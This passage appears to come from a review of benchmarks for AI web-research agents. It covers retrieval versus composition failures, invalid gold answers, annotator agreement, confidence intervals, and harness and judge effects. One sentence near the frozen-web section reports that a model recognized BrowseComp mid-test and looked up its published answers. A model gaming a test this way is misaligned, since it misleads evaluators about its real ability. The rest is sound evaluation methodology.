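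TaxoBench also has a mode in which models receive all the experts' papers and only have to organize them. Zhang and colleagues compare groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0% for random groupings and is 100% for identical ones. o3 scored 4.1% when it had to find the papers itself, with missed papers counted against it. Seven newer models that received the papers scored between 22% and 35% at their lowest reasoning settings. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval because the models differ.

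On ten surveys, two people who built their own categories agreed with each other at only 22.9%, while models agreed with the published survey at 35.8%, so scores below 100% don't show that models group papers badly. Models are more clearly weak at building the hierarchy. Experts' trees averaged 4.9 levels, and models' trees averaged between 3.0 and 4.0. When prompts asked for deeper trees, three of four models added levels, but their categories didn't match the experts' any better. Models thus had trouble organizing the papers even when they didn't have to find them.

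BrowseComp-Plus has a fixed set of documents, so researchers can test the same agent with different search engines. Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, first tested GPT-5 with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares meanings, it answered 70.1% correctly. Only the search engine changed, so the gain of 14 points came from better search results. That gain is equal to about a third of the errors GPT-5 made with BM25. The 30% of questions it still got wrong may include both retrieval and composition failures, because the better search engine also misses some relevant documents.

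Weaker agents may benefit less from better search. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried six neural retrieval models in Sieve with a 30-billion-parameter agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. Accuracy ranged only from 34.6% to 38.0%, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 37.0%. The comparison isn't exact, because Sieve combined every neural model with BM25 and let the agent filter the documents, which left less room for improvement.

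Finding gold pages for more questions didn't always lead to more correct answers. Without filtering, the same agent saw at least one gold page for 62.9% of the questions and answered 34.9% correctly. With filtering, it saw one for only 56.6% but answered 37.2% correctly. The difference in accuracy is small and could be due to chance, but the six points of extra recall didn't produce a matching gain.

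The VeriGUI Team's *VeriWeb* (2025) separates the stages of a task rather than searching from reasoning. Its 302 tasks have an average of 4.3 subtasks, each with its own recorded answer. In one example, the agent must list all films that earned more than a billion dollars, find the one with the highest return, identify its most important award and name the city where the ceremony was held. The team tests agents on the whole task, on the first subtask alone, and on the whole task with the first answer supplied. The first subtask usually calls for a broad search and the later ones for a chain of lookups, so comparing these settings can show which part is harder for an agent.

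Supplying the list of films removes the filtering as well as the search, so these results can't fully separate retrieval from composition. The overall scores don't separate them either. The most successful agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10.3% of the tasks but got 35.3% of the required items right. An agent can find much of an answer without completing it, as with the lists in DeepSearchQA.

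### Hidden targets, long lists and named sources

Sorting the questions by what the agent knows at the start removes much of the disagreement. In BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, the agent starts with only clues to the target, and several kinds of evidence suggest that finding the target is the main difficulty. Exploration failures dominate, no gold page appears in about two thirds of Tongyi DeepResearch's failures, and a better search engine alone greatly improved GPT-5's score. SearchAuditor only partly supports this explanation. Coverage gaps and candidate mismanagement, the two causes most closely tied to choosing where to look, together account for 50% of its failures. Another 19% come from accepting a candidate that visibly breaks a condition, which better searching wouldn't necessarily prevent. DRBencher provides no evidence either way, because its models had no search tool.

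The difficulty of collecting a long list depends mainly on whether someone has already published it. TaxoBench's agents had to decide which papers belong to a topic, and the GPT agents in MExAS had to pick out documents that no index marked as relevant. Both groups missed many items. In Ko-WideSearch, by contrast, GPT-5.5 found nearly all the right items.

When a question names its subject or source, agents usually reach a relevant page and fail at a later step. In GAIA, a low share of failures came from exploration, and in DeepWeb-Bench, missing sources explained only 12 to 14% of failures. These later failures aren't always mistakes in combining facts. In *FinDeepIndicator*, most first errors were wrong or missing data, and fewer than 3% were calculation errors. WebAggregatorQA mixes named sources with hidden subjects and long lists, which may be why its results can be cited as evidence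 of failure at either finding or combining facts.

Findings differ even on the same benchmark, GAIA. Zhou and colleagues place only 6% of failures in exploration, but Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 41 of its 50 flawed runs. An agent that stops too early may have chosen the right direction but still lack a fact it needed. Because the direction was right, Zhou and colleagues would count this retrieval failure under a later stage, while Yu and colleagues would describe it as a decision to stop.

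## How reliable are the scores and the category labels?

Question labels have some of the same problems as error labels. A language model labelled the operations in WebAggregatorQA by reading the reference solutions, and Wang and colleagues used those labels to identify which operations are associated with failure. They don't report how often people would choose the same labels.

### One question, several solutions

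A category label describes one solution to a question, but a question can have several. For example, a question might ask how many visitors the Norwegian museums among the four received in 2025. The reference solution might filter the museums by country and add up the remaining figures, which are set operations. An agent that finds a tourist-board page naming the two Norwegian museums only has to add two numbers, which is an element operation.

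One WebAggregatorQA question allows different solutions. The agent must find average growth rates between 2014 and 2023, using the World Bank's own rates where they exist and calculating the others. Whether a step is retrieval or calculation therefore depends on what the World Bank publishes.

To check the labels, at least two people would have to label the same questions independently, using written definitions and without seeing the model's choices. Some should label the reference solution, while others solve the question first and label their own solution. If people agree when labeling the reference solutions but not when labeling their own, the labels depend on which solution the question writer recorded.

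A question can have several labels, so the comparison has to cover each label separately. It also has to allow for chance. Suppose two people each mark 95 of 100 questions as containing an element operation, but pick them at random. They will still agree on about 90 questions. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements and Dₑ is the share expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, both shares are about 9.5%, so alpha is about 0 despite the 90% agreement. Rare labels such as forecasting need a larger sample, because a single disagreement can change their alpha a lot.

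### Wrong gold answers

Lee and colleagues measured how many of DRBencher's generated questions were valid. Annotators reviewed 354 questions, and the first author made the final decision on each. They judged 268 (76%) valid and found faults in the other 86.

| Fault | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong data | 30 | A company's figures have changed since the database entry |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | The clues fit more than one entity |
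| Invention by the language model | 19 | A compound "found in" an organism becomes one "produced by" it |
| Wrong entity | 9 | The recorded entity doesn't match the clues |
| Fact attached to the wrong entity in a chain | 4 | A mountain pass gets the borders of its mountain range |

Outdated data mainly affected finance, where it caused 22 of the 35 faults and only 66% of questions were valid. An agent that finds the current figure for a question whose reference answer is outdated is marked wrong. In geophysics, where elevations and areas rarely change, 86% of questions were valid.

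Two annotators both judged 159 of the 354 questions and agreed on 76% of those, with an alpha of 0.30. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 66%, because the annotators approved most questions. Lee and colleagues note that an alpha below 0.667 is too low to use the labels without further review, so the first author decided the disputed cases.

Of the 38 disagreements, 25 involved a possible invention and only four involved outdated data. Annotators can check a database entry, but they have to judge whether a paraphrase overstates a fact. The 76% figure therefore depends partly on how strict one person was.

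Wrong gold answers and unreliable scoring also limit how high an agent can score. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 89 web research tasks in *Deep Research Bench* and estimated that a perfect agent would score about 0.8 out of 1, because of subjective judgements, possible errors in the gold answers, and the use of language models in scoring. The best agent, running on o3, scored 0.51, about 0.3 below this estimated maximum.

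### What happens when builders discard solved questions

DRBencher's program discarded every question that gpt-oss-120b solved in at least half of its attempts. This filtering keeps a benchmark hard, but it lowers scores and can increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose a program generates 1,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong gold answer, and a model solves 60% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong gold answer. Discarding the questions it solves leaves 360 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 10% to about 22%.

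| | Sound questions | Wrong gold answers | Share with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discarding solved questions | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After | 360 | 100 | 22% |

All the faulty questions survive, because the model's correct answers to them count as failures. A perfect agent would now score at most 78%.

Annotators saw DRBencher's questions only after this filter, so the filter may be part of the reason 24% of them were invalid. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded questions were faulty. The annotators then removed the faults they found, but a particular model tended to fail the 268 questions that remained.

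Another filtering model would have produced a different benchmark. When Lee and colleagues filtered the same generated questions with two models, gpt-oss-120b left 113 questions and Llama 4 Maverick left 193, with 89 in common. They point out that the gold answers to the 89 shared questions were identical in both sets, which was guaranteed because the program computes the answers before it applies either filter.

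### How precise are scores from 159 questions?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 45 of WebAggregatorQA's 159 questions correctly, or 28.3%. On another 159 questions of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the model's long-run success rate on such questions. The Wilson formula works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

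Here p is the observed score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96.

| Model and questions | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all levels | 45 of 159 | 28.3% | 22% to 36% |
| GPT-5, all levels | 46 of 159 | 28.9% | 22% to 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, level 3 | 4 of 36 | 11.1% | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 8 of 36 | 22.2% | 12% to 38% |

At level 3, the two models' intervals overlap by more than half their length. A benchmark would need about 870 questions to estimate a score of 28% to within three points.

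DeepSearchQA has 900 questions, and Gupta and colleagues give margins of error of about three points for most scores. A score and its margin together imply a sample size. GPT-5 Pro's figures are consistent with all 900 questions, but the Gemini Deep Research Agent's imply only about 864, and Claude Opus 4.5's about 837. Some answers may have been missing or impossible to grade. If the missing answers count as failures, the Gemini agent's share of fully correct answers falls from 66.1% to 63.4%, which puts it behind GPT-5 Pro. The gap between the two is within the margin of error either way, so the table doesn't establish which is better on this measure.

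A confidence interval accounts only for the randomness of sampling questions, not for wrong gold answers or differences in how researchers run the test.

### Harness, budget and judge

The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses. A recent example comes from interactive puzzle games, not web search. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness that let it keep notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The second result also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

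Bosse and colleagues saw a similar effect on web research. They found that o3 did better in ChatGPT with search than in their own harness. The ChatGPT version also beat every other commercial product they tested, including OpenAI's Deep Research. They noticed that it tended to check its answers before finishing, and they suspect that OpenAI's instructions encourage this. They tested each product only once on 66 tasks, so they aren't confident that a larger sample would confirm the difference.

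Allowing more attempts or using more agents also raises scores. The Qwen3-32B model that Wang and colleagues trained solved 26.4% of WebAggregatorQA in one attempt and 35.2% when at least one of three attempts had to be right. On BrowseComp, Anthropic reports 83.7% for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 86.6% for several working together.

Language models that judge answers also make mistakes. If a judge rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, an agent with a true score s gets s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w. If both error rates are 5%, a true score of 28% becomes 30% and a true score of 90% becomes 86%. Judging errors can therefore make weak agents look better and strong ones look worse. DeepSearchQA uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and WebAggregatorQA uses GPT-4.1, but neither paper reports how often its judge agreed with people.

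Scoring rules can differ even within one project. DRBencher's filter accepted answers within 5% of the gold answer when choosing questions, but Lee and colleagues allowed only 2% when they scored models in the final test.

### Which models could search?

An agent's tools affect its score even more directly. Three of the ten systems in DeepSearchQA's results are research products built to search the web. Gupta and colleagues don't say what tools the other seven had. GPT-5 Pro evidently had some web access, because it found the spreadsheet of airport data that it couldn't open.

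Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 40.2, and 51% of its answers contained no correct item. The technology site All Things How lists an F1 of 91.3 for the next version, Opus 4.6, and 89.1 for Opus 4.7. The 51-point jump from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 suggests that the test conditions also changed, though the model's improvement may explain part of it. Until we know which tools the models had, the low scores are poor evidence that the earlier Claude models couldn't compile complete lists.

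The models tested on DRBencher apparently answered from memory. Their errors are consistent with this, since Lee and colleagues attribute 64% of Opus 4.6's failures to wrong property values and another 15% to calculation errors.

### A web that changes, and a frozen copy

Benchmarks on the live web become harder to interpret over time because pages change or disappear. Two agents tested a year apart may face different tasks even if the questions are the same.

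Bosse and colleagues address this with RetroSearch, which gives agents a stored copy of the web. They collected pages for each task in advance, with a median of between about 10,000 and 111,000 pages depending on the type of task. When an agent searches, RetroSearch works as follows:

1. It runs the query on the live Google index.
2. It removes every page that is missing from both the stored collection and the web archives it uses.
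3. A language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page from the stored text.
4. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format and can open only the stored versions.

They compared 11 models on the live web and on the frozen copy. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Live web | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
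| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on the frozen copy than on the live web, and the overall average was 0.03 lower. The models' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. The frozen copy is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting their exact scores on the live web.

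A frozen copy has its own biases. Every agent fails a task if the copy lacks a key page, and the task becomes easier if the copy lacks misleading pages. Bosse and colleagues point out that wrong paths are harder to anticipate than the right one. Some drift also remains because live Google still determines the order of the search results. During training, newer models may also have learned facts that date from after the snapshot.

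Bosse and colleagues took about a quarter of their tasks from other people's published analyses, and blocked agents from opening the source so that they couldn't copy the answer instead of deriving it. Agents might also find a benchmark's published answers. Lee and colleagues note that a model has already recognized BrowseComp during a test and found its answers.

### Which benchmarks still separate the newest agents?

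OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, includes BrowseComp scores for four recent models.

| Model | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The top three are within 1.1 points of each other. If the scores cover all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, each has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 1.6 points, so the benchmark no longer separates these three. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, which favours models tested at more settings. Because so few failures remain, studies of why older agents failed on BrowseComp may be of little use for understanding the newest ones.

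Developers also choose different tests, which makes comparisons harder. OpenAI's table has no results for GAIA, DeepSearchQA or WideSearch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, lists only two benchmarks under agentic search, Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO.

Opus 4.6 had already reached an F1 of 91.3 on DeepSearchQA before the autumn, which left little room for improvement, although the benchmark's stricter measure, which counts only fully correct lists, may still separate agents. The GAIA scores from 2025 are too old to show whether that benchmark still distinguishes the newest models, but Wang and colleagues already described it as close to saturation.

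Tasks that ask for complete lists or tables leave more room for improvement. On Ko-WideSearch, the Korean counterpart of WideSearch, even GPT-5.5 got few tables fully right. The autumn's agents also differed widely in their recall on MExAS, partly because they ran in different harnesses.

### Does training on aggregation improve aggregation?

If aggregation is a distinct skill, training on aggregation questions should improve aggregation more than other skills. Wang and colleagues ran a GPT-4.1 agent on their training questions and kept 6,184 trajectories with correct answers and valid formatting. They then trained four Qwen models to imitate the actions in these trajectories.

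| Model | GAIA before | GAIA after | WebAggregatorQA before | WebAggregatorQA after | WebWalkerQA after | XBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 40.8% | 6.3% | 14.5% | 44.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.2% | 51.5% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 45.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 42.7% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8% | 56.3% | 14.5% | 26.4% | 43.5% | 58.0% |

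The GAIA scores are for the 103 text-only questions. All four models improved on both benchmarks that have scores from before training. Wang and colleagues found almost no overlap between their training questions and GAIA, so the models probably didn't just memorize similar questions. For WebWalkerQA and XBench, they don't report how the models did before training, so readers can't calculate the gains. All four trained models beat GPT-4.1's score of 39.9% on WebWalkerQA, and three beat its score of 37.0% on XBench.

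These gains could have causes other than better aggregation. The trajectories also contain examples of how to write valid tool calls, choose search queries and recover when a page doesn't load. A model that often failed at these steps before training would improve on almost any web benchmark by learning them. The gain on WebWalkerQA, which has many simple lookups, fits this explanation.

Results for other training data support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B scored 52.2% on GAIA after training on WebShaper, which Wang and colleagues classify as lacking compositional reasoning, and 53.2% after training on WebSailor. With WebAggregator it scored 51.5%, at most two questions fewer, so the dataset's focus on aggregation gave this model no visible advantage on GAIA. On XBench, the model scored slightly higher with WebAggregator than with WebSailor, 56.0% against 53.3%. These comparisons are also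 imperfect, since the projects differ in their training methods and harnesses.

Wang and colleagues also cite a change in behaviour as evidence. They had GPT-5 sort 500 steps from each model into routine planning and compositional reasoning. Training raised the share of compositional reasoning from 18.6% to 26.2% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 31.4% to 32.6% for Qwen3-32B, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Yet Qwen3-32B improved more than Qwen3-8B on WebAggregatorQA. After training, it solved 15 questions instead of 11 at level 1, 24 instead of 10 at level 2, and three instead of two at level 3, so almost all of its gain came from the easier questions.

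Deep Research Bench has separate tasks for finding a number and for deriving one from several sources, but their scores are hard to compare. Bosse and colleagues warn against comparing scores between types of task because the individual tasks differ too much. Deriving a number also usually involves finding several first.

A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on lookup questions only and the other on aggregation questions only, using equally long trajectories from the same pages, tools and teacher model. Researchers would then test both copies on new lookup questions and on new aggregation questions, running the aggregation test once with search and once with all the evidence supplied. If the copy trained on aggregation did better on aggregation questions even with the evidence supplied, but no better on lookup questions, its training would have improved its ability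 to combine facts rather than its general skill at using the web.
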